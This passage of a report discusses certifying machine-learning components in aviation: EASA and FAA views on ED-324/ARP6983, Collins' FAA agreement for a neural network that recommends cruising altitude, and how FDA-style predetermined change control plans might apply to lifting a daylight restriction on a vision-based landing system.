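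The two authorities also have different doubts about ED-324/ARP6983. EASA is concerned that it will arrive too late to support the new rules, while the FAA thinks it focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. An applicant with a coverage gap who seeks both approvals therefore needs to keep evidence about the process, such as a well-documented decision to exclude night landings, and evidence about the model, such as the detector's results at night.

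Collins has already reached one agreement with the FAA, for a product that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The product uses a small neural network in place of a more demanding calculation. Collins submitted a paper describing the network, its ODD, the origin of the data, the training procedure and the test results. The FAA then approved a means of compliance in an issue paper, its document for settling new certification questions. The agreement shows that existing procedures can accommodate a learned component at assurance level D, although the network was not held to looser requirements for being only a small part of the software. The agreement is less informative about missing data, because a developer replacing an existing calculation can usually run it to produce correct answers for any condition, and no such calculation exists for real runways in fog.

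The other complaint is vagueness, which prompted both the table method in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* and the thresholds that Stefani and colleagues proposed. EASA has to leave some freedom because the right threshold depends on the hazard, but an applicant may learn only late in a project that the certifier wanted a different measure. Agreeing the bins, measures and limits with the certifier before collecting data reduces that risk.

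For military aircraft, the difficulty is certifying changes quickly enough. De Cacqueray and colleagues, of Airbus Defence and Space, found that the draft process could be applied to both of their hypothetical systems. But an opponent can introduce new decoys or jammers, and each response may require a new model and another certification or qualification. The researchers expect more frequent updates than in typical civil projects and suggest that the framework may need adjusting to allow faster ones.

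### Approving changes in advance

US medical device law has one such arrangement. Since December 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one, provided that it follows the plan. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI software, finalised in December 2024, divides a plan into three parts:

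- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how it will manage data, retrain the model, test it against fixed acceptance criteria and release the update.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

The device must keep its intended use. Within that limit, the FDA gives examples of changes that resemble closing a coverage gap, such as accepting the same type of signal from a new source or adapting a device to a particular group of patients. If a new version fails the acceptance criteria, the manufacturer should record the failure and not release that version.

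A similar plan for the landing system could specify how to lift the daylight restriction. It would set requirements for realistic night images and the number of airports, and it would require the 149 real landings without a miss and tests showing that daytime performance has not fallen. The developer would have a clear target, and the certifier would have set the criteria before anyone knew which ones the new model could pass.

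The certifier would also have to judge those criteria before seeing any good data collected at night. The team might discover only later that approach lights dazzle the camera or that pilots use the system differently after dark. Lifting the restriction would change the flight manual, crew training and the safety assessment as well as the software. Advance approval therefore suits a smaller change better, such as adding images of more airports within the existing daylight limit, where the hazards and operating conditions stay the same. For night landings, the plan could settle the tests in advance and leave final approval until the certifier has seen the results.
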